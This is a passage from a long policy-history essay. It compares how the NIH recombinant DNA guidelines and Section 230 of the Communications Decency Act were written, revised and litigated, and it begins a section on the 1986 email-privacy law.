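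The committee used the donor's kinship to humans as a proxy for danger because it thought mammalian DNA was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. Nobody had tested whether kinship predicted danger. The scientists at Asilomar also worried that a bacterium might turn an animal gene into a toxic protein. In 1977 Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, who had both attended, led separate teams that found interruptions within the genes of a virus that infects animal cells. Other researchers soon found them in animal genes. Bacteria can't remove these interruptions, so they usually can't make a protein from an unedited animal gene. This made the production of toxic proteins, one of the main fears of 1975, much less likely than the scientists had supposed.

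Britain's advisory group began with a short list of minimum rules and developed them through decisions on particular experiments, as in common law. The Americans instead wrote a long code with no procedure for changing it.

### Two years for one revision, then one every three months

Fredrickson acknowledged that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who would have known how hard it is to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. But NIH had promised frequent changes without saying how it would make them, so opponents could challenge the process. The National Environmental Policy Act, a 1969 law mostly associated with dams and highways, also required an environmental impact statement. NIH had issued the guidelines before finishing one because the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold" and cities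 were threatening to act. Two groups of opponents sued in May 1977.

One lawsuit sought to stop an experiment that NIH scientists had designed to measure the risk of recombinant DNA, but the court refused to block it in March 1978. The scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, and mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected.

In June 1977, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH took another eighteen months to change its rules, publishing two drafts, mailing the second to more than 2,500 people and holding public hearings. The new version took effect in January 1979, two years after the committee had begun work on it.

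That version included a process for revising it. Anyone could propose a change, NIH had to publish the proposal at least thirty days before a committee meeting, and the committee discussed it in public before advising the director. Between April 1979 and August 1982, NIH published thirteen sets of actions under the guidelines. The main steps in the table come from Talbot and from Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

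| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | First guidelines, with a list of banned experiments and no amendment procedure |
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, exemptions for the safest experiments, an amendment procedure, and a committee of 25 voting members |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers need only notify a local committee |
| November 1980 | Further cuts in containment and notification |
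| July 1981 | Exemption for work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules with fewer prior approvals, still mandatory for institutions with NIH money |

About 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption removed most of the field from the rules. In April of that year, Baltimore and the biologist Allan Campbell had proposed going further by making the guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. A working group under Susan Gottesman disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for her alternative, which kept the guidelines mandatory for NIH-funded institutions and kept prior review for certain experiments.

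The loosening rested on better evidence than the original rules had. By 1983, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported no demonstrated hazard. Experience with recombinant DNA accumulated within a few years because each trial was small, cheap and frequent. Early reactor regulators could not learn this quickly because they had only a handful of plants to watch. The evidence was strongest for K-12, the organism most researchers had used, and it could not rule out a rare disaster with a more dangerous organism.

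### Money in place of law

The guidelines did not have the force of law, but they worked because NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture paid for most of the research and required the researchers they funded to follow them. A researcher who broke the guidelines risked losing a grant, which could close the laboratory. An American investigator who carried out the first human gene-transfer experiments, in Italy and Israel in 1980, was censured for misleading regulators and lost access to NIH funding, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).

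NIH also needed few new institutions because most universities already had committees for laboratory hazards, and these took over much of the daily checking. According to the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, the field was also small enough to keep more or less under control, with "a very tiny number of people" doing such work in the 1970s (Michigan Public, 2025).

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations because he could revise them more easily. But the revision took two years, which shows that informal rules can also be hard to change. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency that funded most of the research should not also regulate it. The same double role had helped discredit the Atomic Energy Commission. NIH handled it better in some respects,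 by publishing the correspondence and transcripts and opening the committee's meetings. By the end of 1978 the committee had also gained members from law, ethics and public health.

Grant conditions could not bind companies that took no federal money. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new law could extend the guidelines to everyone, and members of Congress introduced sixteen bills that year, by Talbot's count. Some would have required laboratories to have licences, and one would have stopped the research pending a risk assessment. Two major bills got through committee, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

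The bills failed for several reasons. Members of Congress disagreed over whether federal law should override state and local law (preemption). Some wanted a single national standard, and others wanted to let cities be stricter. Scientists had shown little interest in legislation until NIH invited their leaders to hear the proposed penalties in February 1977, and then they lobbied hard against it. Having guidelines that worked also made a statute seem less urgent, and the Falmouth meeting weakened the case that the danger was great. The threat of a law probably strengthened the guidelines for a while, because it gave scientists good reason to show that they could follow them.

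From January 1980, NIH invited companies to follow its guidelines voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. Firms that wanted to grow more than ten litres of engineered bacteria, including makers of human insulin, asked for approval although no law required it.

### Why companies came to want local rules

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, acted without waiting for Congress. Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing critic of the university, read about the plan in a newspaper and called hearings. He considered a laboratory in a crowded city a matter for local residents, and he asked what Harvard would pour into the sewers. The city council called a moratorium, which lasted three months by one account and six by another. It also appointed a review board of residents that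 included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business.

Talbot reports that none of the board's members had known anything about recombinant DNA and that they heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The council turned these recommendations into an ordinance, which also banned P4 work and applied to anyone in the city, whoever paid for the research. Baltimore complained to MIT that the ordinance forbade some experiments that NIH allowed.

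Cambridge accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and by 1979 its oversight committee had lost too many members to function (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The biotechnology company Biogen drew attention to the repeal in 1980, when it wanted to open a laboratory in the city. Biogen then helped the city write a new version, which the council passed by eight votes to one in April 1981. The new ordinance required companies to pay for monitoring and accept annual inspections.

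Biogen wanted rules because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and feared that the city might change its mind later. When a rival, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had no such ordinance, it met two hundred worried residents and gave up on the site. It then moved to Boston, where it faced another fight over new rules, before settling in Cambridge in 1982.

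The ordinance was soon tested in practice. On 4 June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink while the company was negotiating for a pilot plant that would grow bacteria at a hundred times the permitted scale. Biogen told the public that the organism was not dangerous, and its president sampled water from the sewers. The plant still opened in 1983. Vellucci attended the ceremony and joked about the tax payments.

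Local rules then multiplied as fear of the technology faded, and about ninety communities in Greater Boston had them by 2024. Banks that financed laboratories wanted proof that a company had its local permits, and the industry's trade group offered towns a model ordinance based largely on the one in Cambridge. Scheffler argues that historians have missed this because they concentrated on university scientists, who disliked outside rules. The Cambridge approach has done well on survival and compliance. Its fit is harder to judge, because the city wrote its rule to protect residents from germs, but the rule has lasted partly by protecting investors from residents' opposition.

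### Fields and patients

The scientists at Asilomar had concentrated on accidental escapes and did not discuss releasing altered organisms on purpose, which researchers soon wanted to do. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly assessed its effect on the environment. The test went ahead in California in 1987.

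The Coordinated Framework of 1986 moved most of the oversight of biotechnology to existing agencies acting under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture took plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and many microbes. Officials would judge a product by what it was, regardless of the technique used to make it. This borrowed existing practice on a large scale, and it was quick because Congress did not have to pass anything. The agencies did not always cooperate, and by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency had said it would stop attending the committee meant to coordinate them until it was reformed. The framework has survived, with updates, but it has not settled the arguments over genetically modified crops.

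Regulation of gene therapy developed similarly. The advisory committee began preparing for it in 1984, when the FDA also announced that it would regulate such treatments. The committee approved its first human study in 1988, and researchers treated a child with an inherited immune disorder in 1990. For several years, a trial needed approval from both the committee and the FDA. The NIH director proposed abolishing the committee in 1996, and in 1997 its role in gene therapy became purely advisory, leaving approval to the FDA. In 1999, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene-therapy trial. Investigators found several failures of oversight, and NIH moved the committee's review of new trials earlier in the process.

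That restored role lasted less than twenty years. In April 2019, NIH (2019) ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials, removed its formal role in biosafety and renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee. NIH argued that the FDA and local committees now duplicated this work. Some commenters replied that local committees lacked expertise and had relied on the national committee's public discussions. NIH answered that the evidence no longer justified special treatment for this one kind of research. The duplication was real, but the change also removed a forum where the public could hear experts debate individual trials.

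### The 2026 draft

On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. Under its *Request for Comment* (2026), responses were due by 19 October and the policy would take effect six months after NIH published the final text. NIH does not appear to have published the final text by early December, so the old guidelines remain in force. NIH's status page, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, still listed them as in force in September.

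The biggest change is that the draft would cover research on natural germs, toxins and modified organisms other than plants, as long as it carries a known or potential risk to human health. The existing guidelines apply to recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they can exclude work with a dangerous natural virus but may require paperwork for harmless engineered bacteria. Use of the technique was a reasonable proxy for danger in 1976, when nobody knew what it could do, but it has become a worse one as evidence has accumulated. Many universities already require their committees to review all research on disease-causing germs.

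Another change would let one committee member approve certain low-risk experiments, a practice the current guidelines forbid, according to a comparison table by NIH (2026). Minor accidents would be reported to the institution instead of NIH, but the institution would have to post every report on a public website. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

The draft would leave open the gap that Congress failed to close in 1977. It covers all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including research that others fund, but it leaves out institutions that receive none. NIH asked the public how to encourage those institutions to comply voluntarily. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the same weakness in another recent federal policy, on screening orders for synthetic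 DNA, and urges Congress to extend that policy.

### Who decided, and what they left out

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, speaking at a fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2025, said people remember the 1975 meeting in three competing ways. Some see it as a model of responsible self-government, some as needless harm to science, and others as an elite shutting everyone else out.

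Critics of the Asilomar meeting have a good deal of evidence. Participants received an open letter from a group called Science for the People, whose signers did not believe that molecular biologists could wisely regulate the field alone, but the meeting never formally discussed it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the organisers narrowed the subject to the risks scientists knew best. The organisers excluded ethics and biological weapons and invited nobody from the developing world. On this view, the fights over genetically modified crops reopened the questions the meeting had left out.

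Hurlbut argued in a 2025 *Science* article, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that self-regulation won scientists autonomy in the short run but led to "reactive distrust". Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, adds that Western scientists dismissed the concerns of poorer countries, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*. The historian Susan Wright has stressed that Congress did not regulate private companies. Critics now make similar complaints about AI companies that write their own safety rules.

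Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, wrote in an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2015) that participants at a reunion twenty-five years later agreed the meeting had succeeded only because they kept to safety. Berg credited the meeting with letting geneticists push ahead without endangering public health. The lack of any known disaster doesn't prove that the meeting deserves this credit, since the organisms may have been harmless all along. Fredrickson thought nobody should judge a decision by later safety or benefits that the people making it didn't know about.

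Both sides may be right about the agenda. Experts discussing a single question could finish in four days, and a meeting that also covered patents, ethics and farming almost certainly could not have. But the public had no say in which questions could wait. It is harder to show that a broader meeting would have prevented the later conflict over crops, which also arose partly from European anger over mad cow disease and distrust of large seed companies.

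Leaving out biological weapons was a more doubtful choice. In June 1982 the advisory committee declined to ban the use of recombinant DNA to develop them, reasoning that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already banned this. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was secretly running a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. A ban in NIH's guidelines would not have stopped that programme, but the episode shows how little protection an existing rule can give when nobody checks compliance.

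The narrow guest list also left out technical expertise, a problem the critics mention less often. Fredrickson blamed the shortage of infection specialists for overly strict rules. A wider group might therefore have produced looser rules in 1976, even though people usually expect outsiders to demand tighter ones.

Some of the scientists came to doubt the value of rules. In 2019 Baltimore, by then a leader in the debate over editing human genes, said of fast-moving science that "to make rules is probably not a good idea" (quoted in slides by Hurlbut, 2019). He worried that rules would not adapt to new discoveries. The guidelines did not adapt for their first two and a half years, but after 1978 NIH changed them about every three months.

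## The Communications Decency Act of 1996: one part struck down, one part in force for thirty years

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, a 103-page law mostly about competition among telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. One of its seven titles, the Communications Decency Act, dealt with the internet, which about 40 million people then used. One provision made it a crime to send or show "indecent" material to children online. Another, Section 230, shielded websites and online services from lawsuits over what their users posted. The Supreme Court struck down most of the criminal provision sixteen months later, but Section 230 is still in force after thirty years.

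The two rules make a natural comparison because the same legislators passed them in the same bill, with the same lack of experience. Neither had a committee hearing or came with a procedure for revising it. *Net Regulation* (Benkler, 2000) counted bills and found that before 1995 Congress had mostly connected the internet with schools, libraries and access to government documents.

### Bookshops and message boards

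American courts have long distinguished between publishing a defamatory statement (a false one that damages somebody's reputation) and distributing it. A newspaper can be liable for a defamatory statement it prints even without proof that it knew the statement was there, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew about the statement or had reason to. In the early 1990s it was unclear whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop.

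Two New York cases reached opposite results. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a company sued over a gossip newsletter about journalism that a contractor had put on a CompuServe forum. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, the federal court compared CompuServe to a bookshop because it exercised no editorial control over the forum. CompuServe won because it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained.

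The other case began when an anonymous user of Prodigy, a rival service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board called Money Talk. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million, according to Editor & Publisher's *Prodigy To Appeal State Court Decision*. In May 1995 a trial judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it had content guidelines, ran software that screened for offensive words and used "Board Leaders" to enforce its rules. Prodigy objected that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after Prodigy apologised, but the ruling stood. Jordan Belfort, who ran the brokerage (Quartz, 2026), later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

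The rulings gave online services a reason to remove nothing, because a company that ignored its message boards had the same legal protection as a bookshop, while one that tried to clean them up was liable for whatever it missed. These were only two trial-court decisions, four years apart, and Congress had little other practice to go on.

### An indecency ban with half a definition

Senator James Exon of Nebraska wanted to keep pornography away from children. In June 1995 he showed colleagues a "blue book" of lewd pictures printed from the web, and the Senate added his ban to the telecommunications bill by 84 votes to 16. In *Section 230*, Christopher Cox cites a study that found 52 percent of the senators who voted for the ban had no internet connection. Cox is not a neutral source, because he opposed the ban as a Republican congressman from California and co-wrote the law known as Section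 230. But Senator Patrick Leahy made a similar complaint at a hearing after the vote, saying the Senate had gone in "willy-nilly".

The final text made it a crime to knowingly send an indecent message to anyone under eighteen, or to display "patently offensive" sexual or excretory material where a minor could see it. Each violation carried up to two years in prison. Website owners had a defence if they checked ages by credit card or adult access code, or took other effective steps in good faith to keep children out.

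Twenty organisations and individuals sued as soon as Clinton had signed the Act, and within a week a judge had blocked part of the ban. Congress had provided for fast review by a three-judge trial court, with a direct appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court. The three judges did the fact-finding that Congress had skipped, making 410 findings about how the internet worked, 356 of which the parties had agreed on. They blocked enforcement of both provisions, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court agreed with them in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*.

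Much of the trouble arose because Exon's drafters borrowed their key terms from older law without the parts that had made those terms workable. "Patently offensive" came from the Court's 1973 test for obscenity, under which a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts in a patently offensive way sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, and lacks serious value. Congress used only one of these three parts. The government argued that a piece of a clear test must itself be clear. The justices answered that "trunk" is clear in a description of large gray animals, but on its own could refer to luggage or a swimming suit.

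The government also relied on a 1978 case in which the Court allowed federal regulators to rebuke a radio station for broadcasting swear words in the afternoon. The justices pointed out that the agency in that case had regulated radio for decades. It had decided when a station could air such a programme, not whether it could, and had threatened nobody with prison. No agency had such knowledge of the internet, and the new ban applied at all hours to everyone who used it.

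The Court objected mainly to the law's effect on adults. A person in a chat group of a hundred had to assume that at least one member was a minor, and there was no reliable way to check ages in chat rooms or by email. Credit card checks would have forced many non-commercial sites to close. A parent who emailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college could have gone to prison if people in the college town found it offensive. The trial court had also found that software to let parents block such material would soon be widely available. Without hearings or detailed findings from Congress, the government could not show why a less restrictive rule would fail. Two justices would have kept the ban where an adult knowingly wrote only to minors, but they agreed that the rest should be struck down.

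The ban's first provision covered messages that were "obscene or indecent", and the justices struck out "or indecent". Sending obscene material to minors remained a crime, because courts had spent years defining obscenity and had already held that the Constitution did not protect it.

Lawmakers kept pursuing Exon's aim after the Supreme Court struck down his ban. In 1998 Congress passed a narrower law for commercial websites, which the courts never allowed to take effect, although it remains in the U.S. Code. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to verify their visitors' ages. In July 2026 it let Texas enforce a rule requiring app stores to block minors from downloading apps without parental consent, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*. Age checks had become far more practical by then. The 1996 ban would probably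 have failed in any year because of its wording, but part of the problem with its approach to checking ages was that it came too early.

### What Section 230 does

Cox and Ron Wyden, a Democratic congressman from Oregon, meant their bill to replace Exon's. The House adopted it in August 1995 by 420 votes to 4, but negotiators from the two chambers kept both bills. The table is based on the text in the U.S. Code, where the section is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*.

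| Subsection | Effect |
|---|---|
| (a) and (b) | Congress praises the internet's growth and sets a policy of preserving the "competitive free market that presently exists" for it |
| (c)(1) | Nobody may treat an online service, or one of its users, as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided |
| (c)(2) | Services are not liable for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable, or for offering tools to block it |
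| (d) | Services must tell new customers that parental controls exist (added in 1998) |
| (e) | Federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims still apply; state laws that conflict with the section do not |
| (f) | Definitions, including "information content provider", which means anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information |

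If a diner posts a false review accusing a restaurant of serving rotten fish, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the review site, which may delete the review or leave it up. If the site's own staff wrote the accusation, the restaurant could sue the site as well. Subsection (c)(2) reverses the result in Stratton Oakmont fairly directly, because it lets a service moderate without fear of liability. The reach of (c)(1) was less clear. Congress had barred courts from treating a service as a publisher, but it had not mentioned distributors. A distributor such as a bookshop can be liable if it knows about a libel and keeps selling the book. The text did not settle whether a website that knowingly leaves a libel up could be liable too.

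Few people in the industry were paying attention to Section 230. The law professor Eric Goldman, then starting out as an internet lawyer, recalls that internet executives were too worried about prison under Exon's ban to celebrate. His *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* (2026) dates the first real sense of the section's scope to 1997.

### The judges fill in the rest

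On 25 April 1995, six days after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, somebody posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" and gave the number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from home. AOL agreed to remove the message, but more appeared. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio announcer in Oklahoma City then read the message on air and urged listeners to call Zeran.

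Zeran sued AOL, though not the person who had posted the messages. He argued that AOL became liable as a distributor once he had told it about them. A federal appeals court rejected this in November 1997. Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, reasoned that distributors are one kind of publisher in defamation law, so the section protected them too. He added a practical argument, which ran roughly as follows:

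1. A service that is liable once it receives a complaint must investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it.
2. It can be sued for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, so it will remove whatever anyone complains about.
3. People who dislike a lawful message can therefore silence it by sending a notice, at no cost to themselves.
4. A service that screens its own boards will learn about more bad messages and so face more liability, which is the incentive Congress wanted to remove.

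The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1998, and other courts adopted Wilkinson's reading. His interpretation of the text is open to challenge. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the court went beyond the statute and its history when it read a broad aim of promoting free speech into a provision meant to encourage screening. Justice Clarence Thomas raised similar doubts in 2020, noting that elsewhere in the same Act Congress had punished people who knowingly displayed material written by others. The practical argument is stronger, but its strength depends on how many complaints are false. Zeran's complaint was true, and the rule left him with no remedy against the company best placed to help.

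No agency administers Section 230, so its accumulated practice came from lawsuits. Goldman counts more than 1,700 cases that have cited it. Judges gradually worked out when a website counts as an author of content rather than its host. In 2008, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that a flatmate-finding website could be liable for questions about sex and sexual orientation that it made users answer, but not for what they wrote in an open comments box. NIH's advisory committee did similar work for gene splicing in its quarterly revisions. But the committee could rewrite its rules when the evidence changed, while judges had to base every answer on the 1996 text.

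### Congress and the courts cut back

Congress made its first large exception to Section 230 in April 2018, after courts had protected Backpage, a classified ads site, from lawsuits by trafficking victims. The amendment allows civil suits by victims and state prosecutions for sex trafficking, including for conduct before it passed. Craigslist closed its personal ads at once. Federal agents had seized Backpage days before the president signed the law, using criminal statutes that Section 230 had never blocked. The amendment also created a new federal offence. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used it only once.

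In 2025 Congress went further with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent when the person shown complains. This is close to the system that Wilkinson rejected. But the Act covers a narrow category of content that moderators can usually recognise, unlike defamation, so false complaints are perhaps less of a worry.

The Supreme Court had its first chance to interpret Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google (2023). The family of a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris argued that YouTube was responsible for recommending the group's videos. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan joked that the justices were not the greatest experts on the internet. The Court decided in a companion case that claims of this type failed under the terrorism statute, and it did not rule on Section 230.

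A federal appeals court then answered a similar question in Anderson v. TikTok (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of a "blackout challenge" in which people choke themselves until they faint. The Supreme Court had recently said that a platform expresses itself when it arranges other people's posts, so the appeals judges concluded that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. Goldman calls this a functional repeal in the states under that court, since anything that counts as a publisher's own expression would lose protection. That may overstate the reach of a ruling about videos a child had not searched for. But Section 230's text gives him some support, because its definitions include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", so the drafters evidently expected services to select content.

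### The addiction lawsuits of 2026

Plaintiffs have also avoided the section by suing over how a product works instead of what it shows. An early success was Lemmon v. Snap (2021), in which parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. Snap made the filter itself, so the claim did not depend on anyone else's message. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Davidson and Brito, 2026) describes many later rulings that narrow the section in the same way. Davidson and Brito work for a firm that represents plaintiffs, but the trend is real.

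The claims now concern features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user's mental health. Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In April the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously let the state sue Meta over Instagram's design, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) reports.

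Defenders of the section think these courts are trying to separate design from content when the two are inseparable. They argue that content is always part of the harm, since an endless feed of blank pages would addict nobody. Goldman regards design choices as editorial decisions about how to gather and present material. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), he objects that the Massachusetts judges read a 1996 statute from scratch after more than a thousand cases had interpreted it. But a notification that wakes a child at three in the morning does its damage whatever the message contains. A feed that ranks videos by how long people watch them is a harder case than the speed filter, which was an easy one.

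In August 2026 another ruling made the section less useful to defendants. Meta and TikTok had asked a federal appeals court in California to stop some of the addiction cases before trial. The judges dismissed the appeals because the section "merely provides a defense to liability", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). Companies must therefore go through a trial before they can appeal on this ground. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* reports that some 2,400 lawsuits can continue and that the judges did not decide whether the section covers design. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will face long and expensive cases. Meta can afford such cases, but one could close a hobby forum that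 would have won.

Meta has also asked the Supreme Court to review a similar case from Nevada, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). Platforms did win in Texas, where a federal appeals court in July blocked a law that would have made them monitor and filter content. In *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, Calvert (2026) argues that one judge's dissent in the case would undermine Section 230.

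### Does it cover chatbots?

Section 230 protects a service only for information that "another" party provides. A chatbot generates its own sentences, and a company that is responsible even "in part" for developing a statement counts as a provider of that statement. On that reading, an AI company is responsible for a false accusation its model makes up, much as a newspaper is responsible for what its reporters write. Cox and Wyden have both said they do not think their law covers such output.

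The opposing argument starts from the definition that lists software able to "digest" content. A search engine that shows two lines from a web page is protected, and an AI summary of the same page does a similar job in different words. A chatbot that accurately summarizes someone else's libel is therefore a harder case than one that invents a libel. No appeals court appears to have settled the question. OpenAI won an early defamation case in Georgia in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, and the court did not rule on Section 230. If courts do exclude chatbots, the 1996 definitions will have produced a sensible result for a technology nobody had in mind, which is some evidence that they were well drafted.

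### Older than it looks

Section 230 may also have lasted because it was less new than it seems. American courts had been relieving the media of liability for other people's words since the 1930s. Under the "wire service defence", for example, a local newspaper that reprinted a story from a reputable news agency was not liable for errors it had no reason to suspect. Skorup and Huddleston argue in *The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law, Section 230* that Congress merely accelerated this trend. If they are right, legislators in 1996 had sixty years of practice to build on, and Section 230 is a poor example of a rule written before experience exists.

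In 1999 New York's highest court ruled, in another case against Prodigy, that the company was not the publisher of messages it had merely carried. The court relied on the common law rather than Section 230, so the Stratton Oakmont ruling might have lost its influence even if Congress had not acted.

But the older defences did not protect a newspaper that knew the agency's story was false, or a bookshop that knowingly sold a libel. Section 230 lost that limit in Zeran. Full protection after a complaint was new, at least for companies that stored and displayed messages. Skorup and Huddleston themselves suggest that platforms could be required to remove clearly harmful material after a notice, where moderators without legal training can identify it reliably. The common law explains why the basic principle seemed natural to judges, but not how far they took it.

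### Why it has lasted

Cox and Wyden offered one explanation in 2020, in a statement that Goldman quotes. They denied writing the section to protect an infant industry. They said they had recognised that no website could realistically monitor everything its users posted, and that the growth in user posts had only made the law more necessary. The text mostly fits this account. It names no company or product, sets no threshold for size or speed, and assigns responsibility to whoever creates a statement, a principle that applies as well to a video app as to a bulletin board. But Cox and Wyden were defending their own work after twenty-four years, and the policy they wrote in 1996 refers to preserving a market "that presently exists". That market was small and competitive, and a few very large companies now dominate it.

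Those companies profit from the section, and critics therefore suspect that this is why it survives, but their influence is a weak explanation. Google and Facebook did not exist in 1996, although AOL helped to shape the text. Facebook supported the 2018 exception, and in 2021 its chief executive proposed making the protection conditional on good moderation systems. Goldman says that no politically powerful group now defends the section in public and that a vote on repeal would pass easily. Doctorow (2026) argues in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* that repeal would help the giants, because small, well-run communities are the most vulnerable to legal threats.

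Disagreement among the section's opponents explains more of its survival. In 2020 Joe Biden wanted to repeal it because platforms left too much false material up, while Donald Trump attacked it because they took too much down. Trump vetoed that year's defence bill partly because it did not repeal the section, and Congress overrode him. Reform proposals have also differed since then. A draft from Senator Warner's office would remove protection from paid content and make platforms prove that they qualify for protection. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in December 2025 would repeal the section two years after enactment, to force Congress to agree on a replacement. In November 2026 senators were hoping to attach online safety measures to the next defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Exon's ban also became law as part of a larger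 bill.

Each reading suits a different part of the law. The rule that a website is not liable for its users' words simply because it hosts them has aged well, since the volume of posts that overwhelmed Prodigy's moderators has grown enormously. The broader protection rests on Wilkinson's factual claim that services could not possibly screen millions of postings. Large platforms now scan nearly everything automatically and choose what each person sees. Software can recognise a known abuse image, but it still can't tell from a review alone whether its claims are true. Courts and Congress have narrowed the section mostly where Wilkinson's claim has weakened, on recommendations, product design and easily identified images.

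By stopping most lawsuits early, the immunity has also kept courts from deciding what a reasonable platform should do when someone like Zeran calls to complain. Newspapers and bookshops have generations of such decisions to guide them. If Congress repealed the section in 2027, judges would have thirty years of cases on who is immune but very few on what careful moderation looks like, though the addiction trials are beginning to add some.

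## Computer privacy, hacking and copyright: statutes written around the technology of 1986 and 1998

Section 230 has aged well partly because it names no machine or file type. Three other American statutes on computers depended more on the technology of their day. Their drafters assumed that email providers kept messages only briefly, that few people used computers, and that copyright owners could pursue illegal copies one at a time. These assumptions stopped being true within about twenty years, and Congress has left most of the work of updating the statutes to others.

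### Email older than 180 days

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended the legal protection of telephone calls to messages between computers. One part, the Stored Communications Act, sets out how investigators can get messages that a provider holds. Few Americans had used email by 1986. In a 2016 opinion excerpted in HackerNoon's *The Background of the Stored Communications Act*, federal judges cited a historian who found that the New York Times had mentioned the internet only once before 1988.

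Email users in 1986 typically dialled in and downloaded their messages, leaving no copies on the server. Disk space was expensive, so providers deleted old mail, and a message that had sat on a server for six months looked abandoned. Congress therefore required investigators to get a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause, to obtain messages up to 180 days old. For older messages they needed only a subpoena, which a prosecutor can usually issue without a judge, or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant.

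In 1986, a message's age was a reasonable proxy for whether its owner still cared about it. The Supreme Court had held in the 1970s that people give up constitutional protection for records they share with a bank or telephone company, so Congress could consider the law's protections generous.

Then storage became cheap. Hotmail launched a decade after the Act and Gmail in 2004 (ZwillGen, 2017), and Gmail offered enough free space that most users never had to delete anything. The law professor Orin Kerr, in *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act*, argues that changes in internet technology have upended the assumptions behind the whole 1986 statute. Congress had worried most about wiretaps, which catch messages as they travel, but once providers kept old messages, a mailbox could reveal far more than a wiretap.

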